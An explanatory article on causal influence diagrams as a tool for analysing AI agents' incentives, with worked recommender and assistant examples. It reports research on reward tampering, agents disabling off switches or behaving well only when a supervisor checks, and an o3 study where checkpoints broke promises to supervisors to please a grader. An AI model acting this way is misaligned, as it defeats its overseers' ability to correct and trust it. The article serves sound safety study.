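# Causal influence diagrams and the incentives of language-model agents

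## Causal diagrams of an agent and its choices

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's situation. Its nodes are the choices open to the agent, the features of the surroundings that matter to those choices, and the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Its arrows represent cause and effect. Since 2019, researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and several other institutions have used these diagrams to study whether one can tell what an AI system will try to learn or influence by looking at its objective and situation, without examining its internal workings.

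*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the variables an agent has a reason to observe from those it has a reason to control. For example, a program that learns to play the video game Pong scores when its opponent misses. If it becomes good at scoring, it will have learned which parts of the screen the opponent cannot reach and will aim there, even though nobody instructed it to study the opponent. The paper also considers more troubling cases, such as a program that sorts job applications and picks up on the applicants' ethnicity, or one that learns from rewards and takes control of the mechanism that hands them out.

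This approach is appealing because designers usually know a good deal about the objective they set for a system and the environment they put it in, while the inside of a large neural network is hard to interpret. But the answer applies only to an agent that is good at pursuing the stated objective, and a trained system may pursue that objective badly or pursue something else.

### Language-model agents and how developers train them

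A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers turn it into a language-model agent by giving it a goal to pursue over several steps and usually connecting it to tools that carry out the actions it writes, such as searching the web or running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents more broadly, as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. Some agents now work for a long time on their own. Anthropic reports on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model has worked on engineering jobs that run for days, directing hundreds of subordinate agents.

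Training usually starts with text prediction. The network receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. People then compare or rate the model's answers, and developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers or sequences of actions, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This score is the training objective, but the finished system may pursue something else, and that gap causes much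 of the difficulty in applying causal influence diagrams to language models.

### Causal models: seeing and setting

A causal model starts from a list of variables and a graph. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y when the other variables in the graph are held fixed. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from Y by following arrows are its descendants. The arrows may not form a loop. Which arrows appear depends on the variables the modeller chooses to include. A single arrow in a coarse graph may become a chain of several arrows in a finer one.

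Each variable also needs a rule for how it depends on its parents. In the simplest models, the rule is a table of conditional probabilities. In a structural causal model, the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the rule is a function, Y = f(parents of Y, ε), where ε is a background variable that represents the influences on Y that the model leaves out. All the randomness comes from these background variables, so their values determine the values of all the other variables.

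Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, illustrates what the arrows add with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and 10% of the time when it is off. Somebody who sees healthy grass should therefore think that the sprinkler is probably on:

P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9.

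Now suppose that a gardener lays healthy turf. The grass is just as green, but its health no longer carries any information about the sprinkler, so the probability stays where it began:

P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5.

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside rather than observing it. Formally, the intervention replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. A softer kind of intervention substitutes a different function, as when the sprinkler's owner fits a timer. Researchers in this field use both kinds to model distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it.

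The frequencies alone cannot determine which way the arrow should point. An arrow from grass to sprinkler would fit them exactly as well as an arrow from sprinkler to grass, but only the second gives the right answer about the turf.

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer about one variable from another, such as whether the sprinkler is likely to be on given the state of the grass. Intervention questions are about the effect of an action, such as whether the grass will be healthy if I turn the sprinkler on. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy, would the grass have been healthy with the sprinkler off?

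The third level needs more than the second, as Carey shows by comparing models that give the same results for every intervention. In one version of that comparison, the first model has 90% of lawns thriving only if watered and the other 10% only if left dry. In the second model, 80% thrive only if watered, 10% thrive whatever happens and 10% die whatever happens. In both models, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, so no experiment that turns sprinklers on and off could tell the models apart. But a lawn that was watered and is healthy would certainly have died without water in the first model, while in the second it would have had a one in nine chance of surviving.

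Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of the hierarchy leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Answering those questions requires assumptions about the causal structure, and a graph is a compact way to write them down. Some formal definitions of incentives and intention are counterfactual, so they have the same problem. Carey accepts that it will not always be possible to avoid quantities that experiments cannot determine.

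### Adding decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds or octagons, are numbers whose sum measures how well the agent does. An arrow into a decision node, often drawn dotted, is called an information edge. When the agent makes a decision, it knows the values of the variables with information edges into that decision and no others.

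Every node except the decisions comes with a rule. The agent chooses the rule for its decisions. This rule is its policy, written π, and it gives the probability of each available choice for every combination of things the agent might observe. Adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, from which one can calculate the average total utility, called the policy's expected utility, V(π). An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, V*. Regret, V* − V(π), is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy on the same task.

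Ordinary influence diagrams are older than causal influence diagrams and make weaker assumptions. Carey explains that they specify the effects of the agent's own decisions, but not what would happen if someone else changed another variable. A causal influence diagram treats every arrow as causal, so it can represent interventions on any variable. Answering counterfactual questions also requires replacing the probability tables with functions and background variables, which produces a structural causal influence model.

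One can compute the optimal policy from a graph and its numbers, but some conclusions follow from the graph alone because they hold for every set of numbers that fits the arrows. For example, if no chain of arrows leads from a decision to any utility node, the agent's choice makes no difference to its success. Most of the early theorems refine this idea, using formal concepts such as the response incentive (every optimal policy reacts to changes in a variable) and the instrumental control incentive (the agent can gain utility by influencing a variable).

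### An assistant and its user

Suppose an assistant answers a user's message, the answer affects the user's opinion, and the user then gives a rating that serves as the assistant's reward. The diagram has four nodes.

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Chance | None |
| Answer | Decision | Message (an information edge) |
| Opinion | Chance | Answer |
| Rating | Utility | Message, answer, opinion |

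The layout follows an example in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), where a recommender system picks posts, the posts shape a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. Here, the answer affects the rating both directly, since users like good answers, and indirectly, through the user's opinion.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the definitions. Half of the messages ask for facts and half for advice, and the assistant can give a balanced or a one-sided answer. A one-sided answer convinces the user 80% of the time, and a balanced one 40%. Users who asked for facts approve of 80% of balanced answers and 50% of one-sided ones, whether or not the answer convinced them. Users who asked for advice approve 90% of the time if the answer convinced them and 40% if it did not. Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0.

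For a request for advice, a one-sided answer has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and a balanced one has 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. For a request for facts, the balanced answer has 0.80 and the one-sided answer 0.50. The optimal policy is to be balanced about facts and one-sided about advice, with an expected utility of 0.80. An assistant that is always balanced gets 0.70, so its regret is 0.10. The rating rewards persuasion, though nobody in the example intended it to, because it depends on the opinion, which depends on the answer.

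Here too, observing a variable and setting it give different probabilities. If the assistant follows the optimal policy and an observer finds that the user is convinced, the chance that the answer was one-sided is two in three. If a friend had convinced the user regardless of what the assistant wrote, the chance would be one in two.

Finally, if users become more sceptical, so that one-sided answers convince only 30% of them, the change is a soft intervention on the opinion node. One-sided advice now yields 0.55, less than balanced advice, and an assistant that keeps its old policy has a regret of 0.025. To avoid this regret, the assistant would have to know about the change and understand what it implies. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) call an agent δ-robust if it stays within δ of the best achievable utility under every shift in a given class.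 A later proof uses this condition to show that such agents must have learned a causal model.

The diagram treats the rating as the assistant's utility. This is a fair description of what training rewards, but a hypothesis about what the trained model pursues. The diagram also simplifies by having a single decision, which is the case the 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues covers. A single decision is enough for a one-off prediction or recommendation, and also for a task with many steps if the decision is the choice of an entire policy. Choosing a policy is the better description of a language-model agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, but it leaves out everything that happens between the calls.

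### Where the approach came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that helps people choose under uncertainty. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and estimated how much the US Defense Intelligence Agency's information was worth. A decision tree, with a branch for every course of events, would have been too large. Pearl's work on causality developed separately, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a model that combined the two. Decision analysts drew the diagrams to help people decide well, but Everitt and the other AI researchers use them to predict what a machine will do, assuming that it decides well.

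Tom Everitt of DeepMind presented the two questions about observation and control at Cambridge in January 2019, in a talk listed as *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). That June, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drew the main proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence in a single notation, so that readers could compare the proposals' assumptions. Ryan Carey recalls discussing Pearl's models with Everitt that year at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The 2021 paper combined a DeepMind preprint with one on which Carey was a lead author.

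Out of this collaboration grew the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies agents and their incentives with causal models in the hope of designing safe and fair AI. In July 2023 Carey and colleagues listed thirteen members:

- Everitt and Jon Richens at Google DeepMind
- Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, Shreshth Malik and David Hyland at Oxford
- Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott at Imperial College London
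- Sebastian Benthall at New York University
- Milad Kazemi at King's College London
- Damiano Fornasiere at the University of Barcelona
- Reuben Adams at University College London

Everitt is an author of nearly every paper on the group's list, so the definitions fit together well, but agreement between those papers is weak evidence that the definitions are the right ones. Most of the early work was purely theoretical, and Carey notes that the thesis contains no experiments on AI systems. Members have since taken the formalism in other directions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends it to agents with limited memory and attention, and includes how they handle information in the model. Its main application is economic simulation.

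## What an agent gains by knowing or influencing a variable

A recommender system that earns a point for every click can gain by learning a user's opinions and choosing posts to match, or by changing those opinions. Everitt and colleagues (2021) use four concepts to make such gains precise. Value of information and value of control measure what an agent would gain from an extra observation or an extra power. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives concern an agent with only the observations and powers it already has.

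Suppose the system shows a user either neutral or polarising posts and counts clicks over two days. Neutral posts bring 5 clicks today and 5 tomorrow. Polarising posts bring 4 today, but they change the user's opinions, and the user clicks 8 times tomorrow. Polarising posts therefore bring 12 clicks in total, compared with 10 for neutral posts.

Suppose that half of the users are impressionable in this way and the other half are steadfast. Steadfast users' opinions do not change, so polarising posts bring 4 clicks today and 5 tomorrow, while neutral posts still bring 10 in total. If the system observes each user's type before choosing, its best policy is to show polarising posts to impressionable users and neutral posts to steadfast ones, which averages 11 clicks per user.

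The diagram has arrows from the user's type to the posts (an information edge) and to tomorrow's opinions. The other arrows are the same as in the earlier recommender diagram, where posts affect opinions and both affect clicks.

### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before making its decision D. The definition compares two versions of the same situation, one with an information edge from X to D and one without:

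V\*(with X → D) > V\*(without X → D).

The agent may choose a new optimal policy for each version. If the recommender could not see the user's type, it would do best by showing everyone polarising posts, for an average of (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5 clicks. Seeing the type adds an average of half a click per user. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since an arrow from a consequence back to the decision would create a loop.

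The graphical test asks whether X could tell the agent anything new about a utility that its decision affects. It uses a rule called d-separation, which traces how information flows through a causal graph. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each node in the middle:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes through B unless we already know B.
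- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if we know B or one of its descendants.

Colliders, such as an alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off, are less intuitive. Burglars and earthquakes are generally unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

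A graph allows a variable X to have value of information for a decision D if and only if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. Everitt and colleagues (2019) apply this test to a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to stay fit. The program sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. The step count is useful because it reflects physical activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate is useless because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, which the program already has. An optimal policy can ignore the estimate, so the information edge from it to the decision is called "nonrequisite". The tests for response incentives and value of control use the reduced graph, which is the original graph with all nonrequisite edges deleted.

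Physical activity also has value of information, although the program cannot observe it. The program therefore has a reason to infer activity from the step count. If the diagram is only an approximation, the program may also find a way to observe activity directly.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision. Formally, there must be a value x and a setting ε of the background variables for which

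D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D_x is the decision under do(X = x). The policy stays the same during the intervention, so the agent cannot make a new plan. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The recommender has one on the user's type, because turning an impressionable user into a steadfast one would switch the posts from polarising to neutral.

A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to D. That is, X must be, or influence, an observation that is useful for the decision.

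A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information, as a fairness example in the 2021 paper shows. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. Gender affects neither. Race has no value of information because it adds nothing once the predictor knows the school. But it does have a response incentive, because a change in race could change the school and therefore the prediction. Gender has a direct arrow into the prediction but no response incentive, because the arrow is nonrequisite, meaning that gender doesn't help predict grades once the school is known.

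If the university stops giving the predictor the applicant's school, the response incentive on race disappears. Race then gains value of information, meaning that a predictor that later gained access to it could make better predictions. The paper connects these results to counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the decision. All optimal policies violate this requirement if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute.

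For safety, a response incentive can be exactly what a designer is after. A system should respond when somebody presses its shutdown button.

### Value of control and the old "intervention incentive"

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X comes about. Let g be a soft intervention, a new rule for producing X from its parents, and let U be total utility. The condition is

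max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where U_g is total utility under the new rule. If the recommender could make every user impressionable, it would average 12 clicks instead of 11, so control over the user's type is worth one click.

The graphical test is whether the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node, which may pass through the decision. For instance, the calorie program could benefit from better tracker firmware, which would make the step count more accurate, but not from a better distance estimate, which it has no reason to use.

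The recommender cannot choose what type of user turns up, but the 2019 paper called any positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this overstates what agents can achieve. Under that definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. The 2019 "observation incentive" had a similar flaw, since a pilot would have one for the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. The 2020 paper therefore introduced response incentives and control incentives. The 2021 paper renamed the latter instrumental control incentives and kept the older ideas under their traditional names, value of information and value of control.

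The older ideas are still useful because designers can overlook an arrow when they draw the diagram. The 2019 paper acknowledged that, if we take the model literally, an agent can do nothing about a variable that its decision does not affect. But the diagram may omit a way for the agent to affect that variable. For example, the right sequence of button presses in a Super Mario game can make the console run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its score. Value of control identifies variables an agent could exploit if it found a way to influence them.

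### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires both that the agent can influence X and that this influence matters to its utility. The definition imagines that X takes the value it would have had under an alternative decision d, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually makes. Write the resulting total utility as U_{X_d}. In a decision context pa, meaning a particular set of observed values, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative d gives

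E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa].

With an impressionable user, the optimal policy is to show polarising posts, which get 12 clicks. Let d be the decision to show neutral posts instead. Suppose the system still shows polarising posts, but the user has the opinions that neutral posts would have left in place. The user then clicks 4 times today and 5 times tomorrow, for a total of 9. The system therefore gains 3 clicks by changing the user's opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive. It has no such incentive with a steadfast user, whose opinions are the same whatever the system shows.

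Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain instrumental control incentives by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects everything else. If the first copy affects utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

In this example the influence also determines the choice, because polarising posts would lose by 9 clicks to 10 if opinions were held fixed. The definition does not require this. If polarising posts brought 6 clicks today instead of 4, they would win by 14 to 10, and still by 11 to 10 with opinions held fixed. The incentive would remain even though the system would show the same posts to a user whose opinions could not change. Some definitions of intention instead depend on whether the choice would change without the influence.

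The concept also doesn't cover side effects. If opinions didn't affect clicks, the agent would have no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but the most popular posts might still polarise people.

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node (X may also be the utility node itself). There is such a path through tomorrow's opinions but not through the user's type. A designer can sometimes break the path by changing the objective, but Carey and colleagues warn that this achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy. A system rewarded for influencing the proxy could make the same choices.

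### What a graph can and cannot establish

Everitt and his co-authors proved that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails a test, no set of numbers that fits the graph produces the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one such set does. No test that uses only the graph could be more precise.

The proof of completeness for instrumental control incentives uses a simple model built on a path from the decision D through X to a utility node. Each variable on the path after D copies the one before it, and everything else is set to zero. The agent can choose 0 or 1, and utility equals its choice, so the optimal decision is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would drop to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

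For the recommender, the tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's type | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Tomorrow's opinions | Not defined | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Not defined | Not defined | Possible | Possible |

Showing that an incentive is impossible is a stronger finding than showing that it is possible, because a "possible" incentive may be overwhelming or absent. If every user were steadfast, the graph would still admit an instrumental control incentive on opinions, even though the agent would have none. The graph alone also cannot be used to rank incentives by strength. We needed the numbers to calculate that influencing an impressionable user is worth 3 clicks.

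The analysis also requires a correct graph. Designers choose what the system observes and what earns it reward, but they are unlikely to know every way posts affect a person. If the graph is missing an arrow, the analysis can wrongly conclude that an incentive is impossible. Causal diagrams also have trouble representing causal relationships that change over time.

Finally, the definitions apply to optimal policies and a single decision. If that decision is the choice of a whole policy, the definitions can't show which step of a long task an incentive belongs to. With several agents, having more information can harm an agent, because an opponent who knows the agent has it may behave differently. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give another example from actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, and the critic is trained to predict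 reward accurately. Together they can act as if the actor were trying to control its environment, although the single-decision test finds no such incentive for the actor.

### The learning algorithm matters too

Two algorithms can learn different behaviour in the same environment with the same reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed this for cases where something overrides the agent's choices, such as a supervisor who interrupts a robot. Their model extends a standard reinforcement learning problem with a rule that determines which action actually takes place, given the agent's policy and the current state.

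An agent that maximizes reward in this setting can avoid overrides that lower its reward in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also adapt its policy directly, for example by behaving well whenever the supervisor checks.

Whether a system learns to do these things depends on how it learns. Evolution strategies test whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so overrides affect which policies they keep. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next state. This calculation leaves out the override rule and assumes the agent will be free to take that best action. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore converges on the policy that would be best without overrides, provided it keeps trying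 every action in every state.

A related algorithm, Sarsa, estimates the value of the agent's current policy. It has two natural versions in this setting. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the next action that the policy selects and ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that actually takes place, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action.

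The researchers tested all four algorithms in a small environment where the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. The researchers also used two simple grid worlds, one where the agent can disable an off switch and another where it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

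| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

The results for the simulated and real tasks were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. Q-learning kept getting caught and scored badly, but Langlois and Everitt suggest that this may make it preferable, because its failures reveal the flaw in the reward. No algorithm did the right thing in both grid worlds. Those that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of interference.

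A diagram of the environment alone would have predicted only the behavior of evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt therefore drew a separate diagram of the problem each algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the environment it trains in. Their main diagram includes an information edge from the override rule to the policy, which could suggest that the agent observes the rule. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew it to make clear that each decision depends only on the state.

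The environments were tiny, and none of the four algorithms is a policy-gradient method, the kind developers commonly use to train language models. The experiments show that the choice of algorithm can matter, but not how it matters for a language-model agent.

### Does a trained network pursue its reward?

A more basic objection is that a network trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, not a goal that training gives it. Training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely by strengthening whatever computations produced them, and those computations need not involve reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training reinforces trash-collecting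 behaviour. Turner sees no particular reason to expect the robot to press the button itself if it later works out that it could.

Turner argues that training need not eventually produce networks that seek reward, because selecting for high reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. The same possibility underlies research on goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy, but their conditions are unrealistic because an agent that really tried every action would soon destroy itself.

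The best reply is that reward and the intended task rarely match exactly. In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should then favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added that small discrepancies between reward and task are enough for this to happen. A model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Turner has since accepted that language models differ importantly from the robot because they have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

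Incentive analysis can also work without assuming that a network cares about reward. Any recommender that reliably gets 12 clicks from impressionable users is changing their opinions, whatever its internal workings. This supports predictions about behaviour in conditions like those of training, but not about what the system will do once its learned goal no longer matches its reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use a causal graph of the training process to describe three kinds of system that could all score as well as possible in training. One seeks reward. Another has some long-term aim and scores well so that developers will deploy it. The third has several narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Their model implies that the training objective limits which goals a system is likely to have, but does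 not narrow them to one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on language models. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

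A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some than in others.

As in the test for a response incentive, the researchers changed a variable (the model's belief about the grader) and checked whether the decision changed. But they measured the response of particular trained models, whereas a response incentive is a property of all optimal policies. The results favour Christiano's prediction that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. They do not show that the model values reward for its own sake, which Turner doubted, because Højmark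 and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader for some further purpose. They also allow that reward-seeking can vary with the situation. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. Reward would then be a good choice of utility node for the coding tasks but a poor one for conversation.

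## Incentives to tamper with rewards or influence users

An agent that pursues reward can sometimes get more of it by interfering with the process that produces the reward than by doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they use causal influence diagrams to work out where tampering can happen and how to design agents that gain nothing from it. They set aside the related problem of gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing the reward process.

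### Three targets for tampering

In a standard reinforcement learning problem, an action A₁ changes the state to S₂, which determines the reward R₂. The designer hopes the agent will earn its reward along this path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the reward also depends on the reward function, which is usually a program on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a node Θ₂ for the current reward function, so that R₂ = R(S₂; Θ₂). If the agent's actions can alter the program, there is a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

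The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one square corrects the mistake if the agent passes. Two other squares act as switches that make rocks or diamonds worth +1 or −1. An agent that simply maximizes the reward it receives will set both switches to +1 and collect everything.

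Developers often train a reward function on human feedback and keep updating it, so an agent may also be able to distort the feedback or stop it from arriving. If we give the feedback its own node D₁, the path is A₁ → D₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. In the grid, an agent tampers with feedback if it steers around the user to keep earning reward for rocks. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function, since the influence still passes through Θ₂.

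The third target is the reward function's input. A reward function rarely has direct access to the state of the world. It gets an observation O₂, such as a camera image, and the agent may be able to change how observations relate to the world. If the node Θᴼ₂ represents that relationship, the path is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

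### Designs that remove the incentive

One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. At step k, the agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t, whereas a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Rewriting the reward function then does not directly increase the sum the agent is maximizing.

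An indirect path remains, however (A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃), because a new reward function would change the agent's later actions, which affect the states its present reward function evaluates. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to protect its reward function from correction. The path disappears if the agent plans as though it will keep following its present reward function, even though it may not. Q-learning, which ignored the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's experiments, may work this way naturally.

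A different remedy is to let the agent learn what the user wants, in a way that stops it from influencing the answer. In direct learning, the reward depends on the user's actual preferences, and feedback is only evidence about them. Another version uses the reward function that the user would have supplied if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The designs lead optimal agents to behave quite differently in the first grid:

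| How the agent evaluates future states | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at the time | Sets both switches to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
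| By the user's actual preferences | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| By the reward function a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

The last two designs let an agent prepare for corrections without resisting them, but both leave it with an incentive to seek information. This incentive is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcibly interrogate its user. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify in advance how feedback relates to preferences. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

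The designer can protect the inputs by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw observation. Taping a picture of a diamond to the lens changes the image, but an agent that remembers doing so should not believe it has found a diamond. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and in a neural network they may be patterns of internal activity that nobody knows how to read.

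These conclusions depend on the diagrams being right to leave out certain arrows. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Path-specific objectives

Most of these designs evaluate the agent's actions using a quantity that its present action cannot change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended this idea from rewards to any part of the environment that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, and a designer would struggle to say which beliefs a recommender system should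 reward and may think it wrong to try.

The method starts by choosing a default action ā. The designer estimates Z_ā, the values that the delicate variables Z would take if the agent did ā. Each available action a then gets the score

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the total utility if a has all its usual effects except those that pass through Z. Since Z_ā does not depend on a, no path from the decision through Z to the utility remains, and so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

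In the earlier recommender example, polarising posts earned 12 clicks from an impressionable user and neutral posts earned 10. Now suppose the designer declares tomorrow's opinions delicate and makes neutral posts the default. Neutral posts still score 5 + 5 = 10, but polarising posts score 4 + 5 = 9, as in the earlier calculation with opinions held fixed, so neutral posts now score higher.

The choice of default does not matter here if tomorrow's clicks depend only on opinions. With polarising posts as the default, both options would get 8 clicks tomorrow, and neutral posts would get 13 clicks in total, compared with 12 for polarising posts. The default can matter when some posts appeal more to a user whose opinions have shifted.

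Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. A designer who cannot do this might use a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop, or freeze them at their current values. Freezing includes some earlier proposals, such as training a recommender on a fixed model of its users' preferences. The estimate is a counterfactual, on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, because it combines the results of one action with opinions that would have followed another. Experiments alone therefore cannot provide it, except for effects over a single time step.

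The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. When the researchers scored actions as though the person stayed on the path, the agent took the long way. It would still take the short way if the person fell into the river for some other reason. For example, when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

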